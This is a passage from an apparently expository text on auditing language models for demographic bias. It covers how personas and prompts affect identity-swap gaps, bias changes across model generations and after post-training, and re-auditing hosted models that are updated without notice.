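A prompt can give an identity to the model or to the person it is judging. A user who writes "You are a Black woman" is giving the model a persona and wants some change in its answers. An identity swap changes the identity of the person being judged, for example by putting a Black woman's name on an application, and should not change the model's answers. The persona can alter the result of the swap, so the auditor should test each persona with each applicant identity.

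In this invented example, a model decides on loan applications under three system prompts. Each cell gives the approval rates for the two names, followed by the gap in percentage points.

| System prompt | Greg Baker / Jamal Jones | Greg Baker / Emily Baker |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 60% / 60%, gap 0 | 60% / 60%, gap 0 |
| Friendly adviser | 75% / 75%, gap 0 | 75% / 75%, gap 0 |
| Strict loan officer | 40% / 32%, gap 8 | 40% / 40%, gap 0 |

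The strict officer turns down more people than the friendly adviser, but that doesn't break the norm, which compares applicants under the same prompt. The norm fails in only one cell. An audit without a persona would miss this failure, and averaging over the three prompts would shrink the gap to 2.7 points. To measure the persona's effect on the gap, the auditor subtracts the gap without a persona from the gap with it. The formulas for a change between two audits also apply here.

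Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs Applied to Recruitment*, varied both the identity of the candidate being scored and the identity of the model's persona. Six small models acted first as a recruiter scoring how well a job suited a candidate, then as a job seeker scoring their own interest in it, both from 1 to 10. In the gender test, half of the advertisements used words such as "competitive" and half used words such as "supportive". In the recruiter role, the supportive advertisements raised women's scores by 0.82 points and men's by 0.26. In the job-seeker role, they raised women's scores by 0.12 and lowered men's by 0.23.

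The wording moved women's scores relative to men's by 0.56 points when the model played the recruiter and by 0.35 when it played the job seeker, so more than half of the effect remained. Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that the stereotype largely disappears when the model plays the job seeker, but they tested each gender separately, and the relevant measure is the difference between the two shifts.

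Kitahara and Yamaguchi's race experiment crosses candidates' race with the wording of job advertisements, and the gap between Black and White candidates appears mostly under inclusive wording. When advertisements included language about equal opportunity, the recruiter gave Black candidates 8.45 and White candidates 7.16. When advertisements for the same jobs used exclusionary wording, which stressed cultural fit and tradition, the scores were 6.25 and 6.16. The fall in Black candidates' scores, which Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe as a penalty, mainly removed an advantage over White candidates that the inclusive wording had brought. In the job-seeker role, the change to exclusionary wording lowered interest by 1.60 points for Black personas, 0.68 for White personas and 0.73 when the prompt gave no race. This difference could be a fair portrayal, since a Black job seeker might well be wary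 of such a firm, and it is not evidence about how the model would treat a Black applicant.

A persona can also change which people the model favours. Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, had copies of a model discuss science questions and try to persuade one another, with each copy told its own persona and the other's. In one-to-one exchanges, copies yielded more often to a partner who shared their persona. When GPT-4o had no persona of its own, it yielded to a White persuader 66.4% of the time, at least 9.9 points less often than to a persuader of any other race. An auditor who tested only the model without a persona would see this racial difference but miss the favouritism towards partners with the same persona.

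### A change of tone or a change of treatment

In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) tested whether a persona that makes a model sound kinder also makes it fairer. They compared twelve personas with the unprompted model in GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each persona made one of the six HEXACO personality traits, which include honesty and agreeableness, high or low. They used three probes, each of which they regard as reaching deeper into the model than the last.

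The shallowest probe was BBQ, restricted to questions where the text gives no reason to name anybody. The bias score is

(1 − accuracy) × (2S − 1),

where S is the share of errors that follow the stereotype. This simplifies to the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of counter-stereotyped ones, divided by all answers, so it has the same form as the gap. Multiplied by 100, GPT-4o-mini's score without a persona was 0 for gender and race but 70 for physical appearance. Personas left such scores high or raised them. Under a dishonest persona, Llama reached 100 for both physical appearance and social class, which means that it gave the stereotyped answer every time. Single scores are imprecise, because the reported values are all multiples of one-thirtieth and so suggest only about 30 questions per category.

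For the middle probe, the models continued sentences from BOLD, a collection of openings from Wikipedia about people and groups. A program scored the tone of each continuation from −1 to 1. Feng and colleagues then calculated the Between-Group Sentiment Gap,

BGSG = [2 / K(K − 1)] Σ |μᵢ − μⱼ|,

where K is the number of groups, μᵢ is the average tone for group i, and the sum runs over every pair of groups. The Amplification Gap is the BGSG under a persona minus the BGSG without one. If a persona lifts the average tone for men from 0.2 to 0.5 and for women from 0.1 to 0.4, everyone gets warmer text but the Amplification Gap is zero.

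The personas often moved the tone for all groups together, and many made it more positive whether the persona was high or low in the trait. But of 144 combinations of model, persona and subject, only a small minority had an Amplification Gap whose 95% interval excluded zero. Among these, several personas narrowed GPT-4o-mini's racial gap by about 0.1, while others widened its religious gap by as much. A disagreeable persona widened Llama's gender gap from 0.06 to 0.36.

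The shift in tone is better established than the lack of change in the gaps. The gender comparison used only 50 continuations per group, and GPT-4o-mini's gap of 0.17 without a persona had an interval from 0.04 to 0.30, so a sizeable change could easily have gone undetected. The BGSG also doesn't measure direction, so a persona that replaced an advantage for men with an equal advantage for women would have an Amplification Gap of zero. When Feng and colleagues had another language model rescore some of the text, the two scorers agreed on the direction of the shift in tone in 76% of comparisons, but on the direction of the Amplification Gap in only 54%.

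In the deepest probe, each model sorted positive and negative words between two identity terms. A score of 1 means that every choice matched the stereotype, and the three models averaged between 0.93 and 1.00 without a persona. Adding personas barely changed the scores, which Feng and colleagues take as a sign that prompts do not reach the model's underlying associations. However, a model that must choose one of two terms gives the same answer whether its preference is strong or slight, so a persona could have weakened the association without changing the score. All three probes also measure only the text that the model writes, not its internal activity.

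Models also differ in how much a persona changes their decisions. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) had three models label 500 social media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech under 21 personas, such as a Muslim or a 15-year-old. They measured agreement between personas with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In GPT-OSS-120B, alpha was between 0.81 and 0.86 for every kind of persona. In Mistral-Medium, it was at least 0.83, except between political personas, where it fell to 0.57. Qwen3-32B's personas agreed much less, at 0.52 to 0.66, though some of the disagreement may be ordinary randomness. All three models judged posts too harshly with or without a persona. The experiment varied the model's persona but not the group each post attacked, so it can't show a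 gap in how a model treats different groups. It does suggest that a firm with a small budget should include political personas in its tests.

### How much bias survives a prompt

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) measured a model's bias in the same way before and after prompting. They used WinoBias, a set of sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The mechanic phoned the receptionist because she was late." For each of 40 occupations, they calculated how much more often the model linked the occupation to "he" than to "she". They first gave the model the bare sentence and compared the probabilities of the possible continuations, then repeated the test with a prompt that posed a multiple-choice question.

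Across occupations, the two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher in all four models, which came from the Llama, Mistral and Falcon families. The correlation stayed at 0.90 or higher in Llama-3-8B when the prompt included up to 100 worked examples, even if these all contradicted the stereotypes. On BBQ questions, it was at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality.

A high correlation means the same occupations lean the same way, but the size of the bias may have changed. If a prompt halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would be exactly 1. In Llama-3-70B, a simple prompt cut the average bias from 22% to 10%, while the pattern across occupations stayed almost the same. An auditor needs both the correlation and the average bias to judge whether a prompt helps, as in these results for Llama-3-8B.

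| Text or method added to the prompt | Average bias | Correlation with bias before prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.8% | 0.98 |
| An irrelevant statement, such as that all people are alive | 28.9% | 0.98 |
| An instruction to avoid bias | 25.8% | 0.96 |
| A request to explain possible stereotypes first | 29.0% | 0.97 |
| Neutral placeholders first, then the original terms | 5.7% | 0.69 |
| A statement that most people in each occupation are of the less usual gender | 9.3% | −0.47 |

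The irrelevant statements are placebo edits, and they show that simply adding a sentence was not enough to reduce the bias. The ordinary instruction to avoid bias did little better than a placebo. The last method worked by pushing the model against the stereotype, and the negative correlation means that the model now leaned that way for many occupations.

Neither of the two successful methods was reliable in other models. With placeholders, the correlation was 0.88 in Llama-3-70B, 0.95 in Mistral and 0.93 in Falcon. A stronger version of the last method, which said "all" instead of "most", reversed the pattern in both Llama models and Mistral but left Falcon's correlation at 0.87. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with better reasoning respond better to such prompts, but four models are too few to establish this. A firm that relies on a debiasing prompt should therefore test it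 again whenever the underlying model changes.

### Do personas expose bias or create it?

Early work used personas to expose biases that did not appear when a model was questioned directly. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gave four models 19 personas and 24 tests of knowledge and reasoning. When asked directly, ChatGPT-3.5 answered that physical disability does not affect mathematical ability. When told to be a physically disabled person, it often gave the disability as a reason for not answering, and it scored 33% lower on average than under an able-bodied persona. The persona of "a human" made no significant difference, so role-play alone did not cause the drop. Instructions to avoid stereotypes had little effect. GPT-4-Turbo had significant losses under 42% of the personas, compared with 80% for ChatGPT-3.5.

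Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models have deep-rooted biases beneath an appearance of fairness. But one of their three persona instructions told the model to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", which encourages it to guess how able such a person would be. Another reading is therefore that the prompt creates a behaviour the model does not have without a persona. Both readings are consistent with the model having learned the stereotype in training, but they differ on whether the stereotype already influences its decisions when no persona is assigned.

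An auditor can use the model's probabilities to test whether a persona exposes an existing bias or creates one. If it exposes one, the name should shift the log-odds of a yes even without the persona, in the same direction and mostly in the same cases. Other personas should reveal the bias too. If the persona creates the bias, the shift should be absent without the persona and should depend on the persona's content, so that an opposite persona reverses the shift.

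The loan example fits the second reading. Under the strict officer persona, the approval rates are 40% for Baker and 32% for Jones, a difference of about 0.35 in log-odds. If the name had the same effect without a persona, a 60% approval rate for Baker would imply about 51% for Jones. Both rates are 60% in the example, so the persona must have changed how much the name matters, not just moved more applicants close to the threshold.

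The best published evidence for exposure is the correlations that Sivakumar and colleagues found, at least for gender and occupation under ordinary task prompts. The favouritism that Li, Liu and Feng found is better evidence for creation, since a preference for whoever shares the persona cannot exist without a persona. So are Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's results, in which different personalities pushed the same model strongly towards women or strongly towards men. Each explanation is probably right for some prompts. A firm that finds an exposed bias should expect it to return under other prompts and may need a different model, but rewriting the prompt may be enough if the persona created the bias.

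### Which prompts to include

The prompt that matters most is the complete one in use, but testing it alone would not show why a gap had changed. A repeated audit should run the same pairs under each of these:

- the firm's current system prompt, word for word;
- no system prompt, as a reference that stays the same every year;
- the current prompt without its persona;
- the current prompt with a placebo in place of the persona, such as an irrelevant statement of similar length;
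- at least two rewordings of the persona;
- the system prompt from the previous audit.

The rewordings are necessary because small differences in phrasing can change a model's answers. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine ways of giving a model the same demographic persona. The models described themselves in less stereotyped terms when the prompt conveyed the persona through an interview or a name such as "Ms. Garcia" than when it stated the group directly. The study covered self-descriptions and survey answers, not decisions about other people, so the size of the effect in a hiring audit is unknown.

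The previous prompt lets the auditor separate a change in the model from a change in the firm's text. Let G(m, s) be the gap for model m under prompt s. Then

total change = [G(new m, old s) − G(old m, old s)] + [G(new m, new s) − G(new m, old s)].

The first bracket is the effect of the new model and the second is the effect of the new prompt. Suppose the gap was 3 points last year and is 2 points now, but the new model under the old prompt has a gap of 6. The new model widened the gap by 3 points and the new prompt narrowed it by 4, so a later edit to that prompt could bring the wider gap back.

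The firm deploying a model often does not know the complete prompt. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, describe how the developer, the deploying firm and other software companies can each add instructions that the others cannot see. They tested six commercial models and found that a user's identity usually affected the answers more when it was in the system prompt than when the user stated it. However, only the system prompt also told the model to stay true to that identity, which may explain much of the difference. Their advice to include system prompts in audits is sound either way. The safest method is to run the pairs through the finished application, with all its hidden instructions, and separately through the model alone for comparison.

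Some products let users write their own personas, and no auditor can test them all. The auditor can instead sample personas at random from the product's logs, with the users' permission, and add a few that are likely to cause trouble, such as a very strict or distrustful one. The auditor can screen each with a few hundred pairs and retest the worst on fresh pairs, because the largest of many noisy gaps is usually an overestimate. The usual correction for multiple comparisons applies. The report should give the gap for each prompt as well as the average weighted by use, because the average can hide a large gap that affects few applicants. For example, if the strict loan officer has a gap of 8 points and handles 10% of cases, and the rest go through a prompt with no gap, the average is 0.8 points.

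## Comparing successive generations of models

The studies below show that gaps in how models treat different groups change between generations, but they often reverse, so that the new model favors the group the old one disadvantaged. This matters to firms that buy access to a hosted model, because they will eventually have to replace it and may expect its successor to treat people more equally, given that developers keep working on bias.

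### Fourteen models, one prompt

Gao and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, giving the same 24,024 pairs of candidates to GPT-3.5-turbo and thirteen later models. The fourteen models come from eight providers. Gao and colleagues started with about 6,000 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and only their names differed. They drew the names from lists that Bertrand and Mullainathan, and Kline and colleagues, had used to test human employers.

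The system prompt told the model that it was a hiring manager screening an application and had to decide whether to offer a telephone interview, answering only "yes" or "no". The next message gave the firm, job title, location and date, and then the candidate's profile, but no job description. Gao and colleagues also made 48,048 pairs that differed in gender and ran them on every model except Grok.

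The table gives gaps in percentage points. A positive gap favours White or male names, and a negative gap favours Black or female names. The flip rates are calculated from the paper's counts of discordant pairs. A dagger marks a gap whose 95% interval includes zero.

| Model | Release | Share of yeses, race test | Race gap | Race flip rate | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
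| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35† | 9.5% | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 52% | −0.16† | 3.7% | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | 8.1% | −0.03† |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16† | 11.7% | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | 9.2% | −2.12 |
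| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | 4.1% | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | 6.9% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | 5.6% | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14† | 7.4% | +0.11† |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | 2.3% | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | 5.9% | −0.67 |

(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.)

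GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model that favoured White names and the only one that significantly favoured men. Nine of the thirteen later models significantly favoured Black names, although the results for Gemini and Grok are no longer significant after correction for fourteen tests. Ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women. Gao and colleagues conclude that the bias reversed direction between generations. Their clearest example is OpenAI's sequence, where the race gap went from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14. They suggest that post-training first pushed models past equal treatment and later brought them back towards it.

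### How much of the reversal holds up

Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between GPT-3.5-turbo and the later models on this test. The thirteen later models all have a negative race gap, with an average of −0.79 points and a standard deviation of 0.79, and GPT-3.5-turbo lies 3.7 standard deviations above that average.

It is much less clear whether the model differs because it dates from 2023, since it is the study's only model from that year. The narrow interval around its gap indicates how the result might vary with other job advertisements, but not how other 2023 models would have behaved. Gao and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Veldanda and colleagues that found no detectable racial or gender bias in a small number of models. They fairly object that its résumés differed between candidates in more than the name, but their own study still includes only one model from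 2023.

GPT-3.5 also does not favour men on every task. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, JobFair, which used real anonymised résumés and found GPT-3.5 biased against men in healthcare, finance and construction. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* summarises an audit with 750,000 prompts in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured names typical of White women, a combination that fits neither side of the reversal. A preference for women in recent models is better established, because Rozado, also cited in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, found one in nearly all of 22 models.

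The later results are also limited because they rely on one prompt. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, gaps near zero under a plain prompt grew once the prompt included a company's details. GPT-5.4-mini's near-zero gap comes from a prompt at least as plain, so it is weak evidence that the model would treat applicants equally in a company's real system.

Successive models in a family differ in several ways at once. Llama-3.1-8B has a race gap of −3.01 and Llama-3.3-70B one of −0.16, but the second model is both newer and almost nine times as large. OpenAI's sequence leaves out GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025 whose gap was already −0.16. The last step in that sequence, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.4-mini, is also uncertain. The gap moved by 0.47 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.89 if the errors in the two audits are independent. From Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to Claude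 Haiku 4.5, the advantage for women shrank from 5.80 points to 0.41, while the advantage for Black names grew from 0.35 to 0.70, a rise that chance could explain.

Outside OpenAI, newer models show little sign of a return to neutrality. The average race gap is −1.03 for the four models from 2024, −0.53 for the five from 2025 and −0.86 for the four from 2026. The newest model, GLM-5.1, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

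Differences in how readily the models approve candidates also distort the comparison. GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of candidates, so few were close enough to the threshold for a name to change the decision. When the average approval rates are converted to log-odds, the difference between White and Black names is about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.12 for Llama-3.1-8B, although GPT-3.5-turbo has the smaller gap in percentage points. GPT-oss-120b approved 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test. Gao and colleagues say they used the same prompt throughout and do not explain the difference. Something about the profiles or the way the model ran must have changed, so its race and gender gaps are hard to compare.

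They also report that models that favour White names tend to favour men, and suggest that something in post-training causes both. This pattern depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. The correlation between the race and gender gaps is 0.31 across the thirteen models with both results, but −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo.

In OpenAI's sequence, the flip rate falls from 5.8% to 3.8% and then rises to 7.4%, so the model with the smallest gap changed its decisions most often when the name changed. Its flips almost balance, with 871 favouring White names and 904 favouring Black names. Gao and colleagues did not run a placebo swap, so we can't tell how many of these flips are related to race. Even if few are, an applicant can still lose an interview because of a name, and a firm choosing between the two models should know that the newer one seems less stable.

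### What post-training does to the gap

Gao and colleagues could only guess at the cause, because they tested finished models. Comparing each finished model with the pretrained model its developer started from is more direct. In 2026, researchers did this in an experiment with 29 models, 20 with post-training and 9 without. They could match ten of the finished models with a pretrained version.

The experiment covers 177 occupations that account for nearly half of American employment. For each occupation, the researchers wrote 100 candidate profiles and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of male or female, Black or White, and disabled or not. Each résumé stated all three attributes in a block of text. In each of 70,800 trials, the model chose between two candidates presented in random order.

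This isn't an identity-swap audit in the strict sense, because the two candidates always had different qualifications as well. The researchers separated the influences with a regression,

log-odds of choosing candidate i over j = β · (difference in identity) + δ · (difference in qualifications) + λ · (difference in position).

The coefficient β measures how much an identity shifts a candidate's log-odds of being picked when qualifications are equal. If β is 0.1, the model picks the candidate with that identity over an equally qualified candidate without it 52.5% of the time.

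Post-training increased the advantage of female candidates by 396% and that of Black candidates by 413%, and it increased the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. The table gives the coefficients behind these percentages for the matched models. The last column shows how often the model would choose a candidate with the attribute over an otherwise identical candidate without it.

| Attribute | Log-odds before post-training | Log-odds after | Increase in size | Chance of being chosen |
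|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.026 | +0.126 | about 396% | 50.6% → 53.2% |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | 413% | 50.5% → 52.4% |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 152% | 49.1% → 47.8% |
| One more year of education | +0.021 | +0.097 | 352% | 50.5% → 52.4% |
| One more year of work experience | +0.094 | +0.399 | 326% | 52.3% → 59.9% |

The 413% increase raises a Black candidate's chance of being chosen over an otherwise equal candidate from 50.5% to 52.4%. The percentage is large because the starting effect is small. Race has a larger percentage increase than gender, even though post-training moved the gender coefficient further (0.101 against 0.077). Small starting effects also make percentages imprecise. The 95% interval for the pretrained advantage of Black candidates runs from about 0.010 to 0.027, and dividing the increase of 0.077 by each end gives anything from about 280% to 770%. If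 the starting effect were zero, the percentage would be undefined.

The last two rows of the table suggest another reason for caution. Post-training multiplied the effect of education and experience by nearly as much as it multiplied the effects of gender and race. The pretrained models chose almost at random, and the regression explains practically none of their decisions. A model that mostly guesses will show small effects of everything, including identity. Part of the apparent increase in bias may therefore come from the model learning to do the task. Vishnubhotla and colleagues similarly found that some apparent changes in safety were changes in ability.

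To separate the two, an auditor can express each effect in years of education. Being female was worth 1.2 years before post-training and 1.3 after, while being Black was worth about 0.9 years before and 1.0 after. The disability penalty fell from 1.6 years to 0.9. On this measure, post-training barely changed the weight of gender and race relative to education but reduced that of disability. The absolute figures still matter to applicants because they determine who gets the job, but they do not show that post-training taught the models a new preference for women or Black candidates.

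The researchers attribute the difference between disability and the other two attributes to post-training. In the post-training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, they found that safety examples dealt with disability much less than with gender or race. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation in one model's data. Training two copies of the same model, one with more examples about disability, would be a better test. The difference is already a good reason for auditors to include disability in the pairs, because if they tested only race and gender, they would conclude that the models favour disadvantaged groups.

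### Would fine-tuning bring an old bias back?

A common worry is that models learn the prejudices of human employers in pretraining and that post-training only hides them. If so, later fine-tuning that erased part of the post-training would bring the bias back. GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for White names makes this explanation seem plausible, and Gao and colleagues assume something like it when they attribute that preference to the pretraining data.

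The matched models offer little support for the idea that fine-tuning brings back an old bias towards White men. They already slightly preferred female and Black candidates before post-training, so if fine-tuning returned a model to its pretrained state, its preference should shrink towards zero but would not reverse to favour White men. A monitor designed to detect the return of the old bias would test for the wrong change.

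However, fine-tuning rarely returns a model to its pretrained state, because it also teaches the model a task. A pretrained model that picks candidates almost at random could hold associations that affect its choices only once it learns to judge résumés. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found that demographic details changed three small models' internal estimates of a user's expertise, even where the text of the answers showed no difference. These changes did not consistently follow the pattern of human discrimination. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, the estimates were high for Black, Hispanic and low-income users. Fine-tuning could plausibly cause such associations to affect a model's answers, but the resulting bias may not resemble that of an earlier generation.

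The experiment also doesn't include GPT-3.5-turbo or its pretrained version, so the origin of that model's preference remains unknown. An auditor who wants to know how forgetting would affect a particular open-weight model can run the pairs on its pretrained version, if the developer has published it. As with a fine-tuned model, the auditor should first check that the pretrained version can tell strong candidates from weak ones.

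### User names in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's own research reached a different conclusion about post-training. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) varied the user's name rather than the name of someone the model was judging. ChatGPT often has access to a user's name from earlier conversations. The researchers took the first messages of real chats, attached different names to the user, and generated new answers with six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest, to two models from the o1 series, the newest.

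In one example, a user asks for five simple projects for "ece", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested education projects about half the time to a user called Ashley but only 5% of the time to one called Anthony.

GPT-4o then graded each pair of answers without being told which name had received which. It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would express a harmful stereotype. The score is

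H = P(the pair follows the stereotype) − P(the pair reverses it).

Like the gap, this score can be positive or negative, so random variation in the answers cancels out on average. If the chatbot gave Ashley and Anthony the same half-and-half mixture of answers, a quarter of the pairs would look stereotyped, a quarter would look like the reverse, and H would be zero.

The scores for gender, averaged over the tasks in each subject area, were below 1%. Writing stories produced the highest scores, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest of the six models. Gao and colleagues also found GPT-3.5 to be the outlier, on a very different task. The results for race are less reliable because GPT-4o's gradings correlated with people's at only 0.67 for comparisons of Black and White users and 0.34 for Hispanic and White users, compared with 0.86 for gender.

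Eloundou and colleagues also compared four of the models before and after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for preferred answers. Across 19 kinds of request, the score after this training was about a fifth of the score before it. The ratio ranged from 0.08 in GPT-4o mini to 0.37 in GPT-4 Turbo.

Post-training appears to reduce gender stereotypes in chat and to increase the effect of gender in hiring. These findings are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Many questions in chat have a right answer, and a better model gives it to everyone. For example, when users named Melissa and Anthony asked "What is 44:4", GPT-4o mini before reinforcement learning gave Melissa a reply about adults and infants and Anthony one about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. After reinforcement learning, it told both that the answer is 11. A choice between two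 similar candidates has no right answer, so a model that has learned to respond to details in a résumé may respond to gender too. Post-training could also encourage answers favourable to women, which would reduce stereotypes in chat and give women an advantage in hiring. Neither study tests these explanations.

A customer therefore can't use a developer's report that stereotyping has fallen as evidence about a hiring tool. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* lists other limits, including its focus on English conversations and common American names.

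### Profiles of bias across releases

Studies that cover more models and more kinds of bias also find that progress is uneven. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) had five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, invent characters, and measured how strongly the characters' traits depended on their name, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation. Some associations weakened in the middle of the sequence and strengthened again in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The measure, Cramér's V, has no sign, so it cannot show whether these associations still favoured the same group.

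Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026), in *Bias Similarity Measurement*, propose that auditors compare whole bias profiles whenever a developer releases a new version. They tested 30 models from the Llama, Gemma, GPT and Gemini families on more than a million prompts. The profile includes accuracy, the direction of errors, how often the model declines to choose, and, for open-weight models, how similar their internal activity is. The prompts test for stereotypes and don't swap identities, but auditors can use the same approach to compare the gaps that identity-swap audits measure for each group and task.

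BBQ's bias score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of counter-stereotyped ones. On questions with too little information to justify naming anybody, the average score went from +2.4 in Gemini 1.5 to −4.2 in Gemini 2.0, so the newer model leaned against the stereotypes and was further from zero. OpenAI's small models stayed close to zero, at 0.5 for GPT-4o mini and 0.2 for GPT-5 mini. These are averages over nine categories, and scores of +20 in one category and −20 in another would average zero, so the auditor should look at each category separately.

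A rise in refusals can hide a model's bias or increase it. Jeong and colleagues found that post-training often led models to answer "unknown" where they had previously named someone. GPT-4o mini often declined to choose on BBQ, but leaned towards women on another test that offered only two people and no option to decline. In Llama 3.2 3B, post-training turned many biased answers into "unknown" but raised the average bias score from 12.0 to 15.7, because it removed more counter-stereotyped answers than stereotyped ones. For example, suppose a model gives 30 stereotyped answers, 20 counter-stereotyped ones and 50 unknowns, for a score of 10. If its successor replaces 5 of the stereotyped answers and 15 of the counter-stereotyped ones with "unknown", it names someone 30 times instead of 50, but its score doubles to 20.

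The way an auditor compares profiles matters as well. One of Jeong and colleagues' measures is the cosine distance between two models' counts of answers,

distance = 1 − (a·b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a and b list how often each model gave each answer. Take a model with 8 stereotyped answers, 2 counter-stereotyped ones and 90 unknowns, and a successor with 2, 8 and 90. The bias has reversed completely, from +6 to −6, but the distance is only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shared unknowns dominate the calculation. A monitor that relied on this distance alone would report that nothing had changed.

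The Llama family has enough versions for a longer comparison. Karanikolopoulos, Papadakos and colleagues, in *D2.4 Report on Benchmarking and Analysis*, tested ten Llama models on four benchmarks where the model chooses between a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped option. They ran each question with the options in both orders and kept only the questions where the model chose the same option both times. The stereotype score is the share of these questions on which the model chose the stereotyped option, and coverage is the share of all questions that they kept.

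| Post-trained model | Stereotype score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.361 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.667 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.739 | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.682 | 76% |

The three later models are the same size, so they form a cleaner sequence than any in Gao and colleagues' study. The score rose from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 on all four benchmarks, then fell almost to its starting level. Part of the rise may reflect which questions remained after the consistency check. On WinoBias, the benchmark about pronouns and occupations, Llama 3.1 gave consistent answers to only 22% of questions, compared with more than half for each of the other two models.

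Llama 2's stereotyping score, by far the lowest of the four models, is an artefact of how the results were averaged. Karanikolopoulos and colleagues averaged eight results for each model, from four benchmarks and two ways of reading the answer. Llama 2 gave no usable answers in four of the eight, and the average counts each of these as zero. The researchers warn that Llama 2's results are unreliable for this reason. Plotting the averages without showing how many results were usable would give the misleading impression that bias nearly doubled between Llama 2 and Llama 3.

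### Testing a successor

The history of these models gives auditors good reason to test for changes in both directions. An auditor who found GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for White names might then run only a one-sided test for bias against Black applicants. Llama-3.1-8B would pass that test despite a gap of −3.01 points, which is larger in magnitude than GPT-3.5-turbo's and in the opposite direction.

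Records and charts should also keep the sign of the gap. Between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, the gender gap went from +1.92 to −1.85. A chart of absolute values would show a fall of only 0.07 points, although the gap actually changed by 3.77 points and the disadvantage moved from women to men. Firms that limit the size of the gap in either direction should therefore track the signed change separately.

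The auditor should test whether a successor's gap is small rather than infer it from the model's release date or reputation. The auditor should run the old and new models at the same time, on the same pairs and prompts. If the old model is no longer available, its stored answers are the next best comparison. Because generations can differ so much in how often they answer yes, the auditor should report differences in log-odds alongside the signed gaps.

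Providers often offer several possible successors to a model, and the choice among them may matter more than the move to a newer generation. In Gao and colleagues' study, the race gaps of the two Llama models, released four months apart, differ by 2.85 points, which is more than the difference between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. If a firm audits the large version of a new model but deploys the small one to save money, its audit does not cover the model it uses.

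## Re-auditing a hosted model whose name has not changed

A provider can change a hosted model without changing its identifier, so a firm may not know that it is using a different model. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023. Facchini recounts that they found large differences in how the same model handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code, and that OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated either model. Another team that Facchini cites compared an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 on 18 biases in managers' decisions and found largely consistent answers. Neither team asked whether a fairness audit of the earlier version still described the later one.

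### One funding decision over 13 months

Facchini ran the same audit three times between September 2025 and October 2026. In each prompt, Facchini told the model that it was an experienced venture capitalist and asked whether it would invest in a start-up that made an AI tool for learning languages and, if so, how many euros. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied between prompts.

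The 36 names covered men and women from six groups: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma. Each name was paired in turn with three elite universities (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three others in the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). This made 216 founders, and Facchini tested each one 25 times, so a full test of one model took 5,400 calls.

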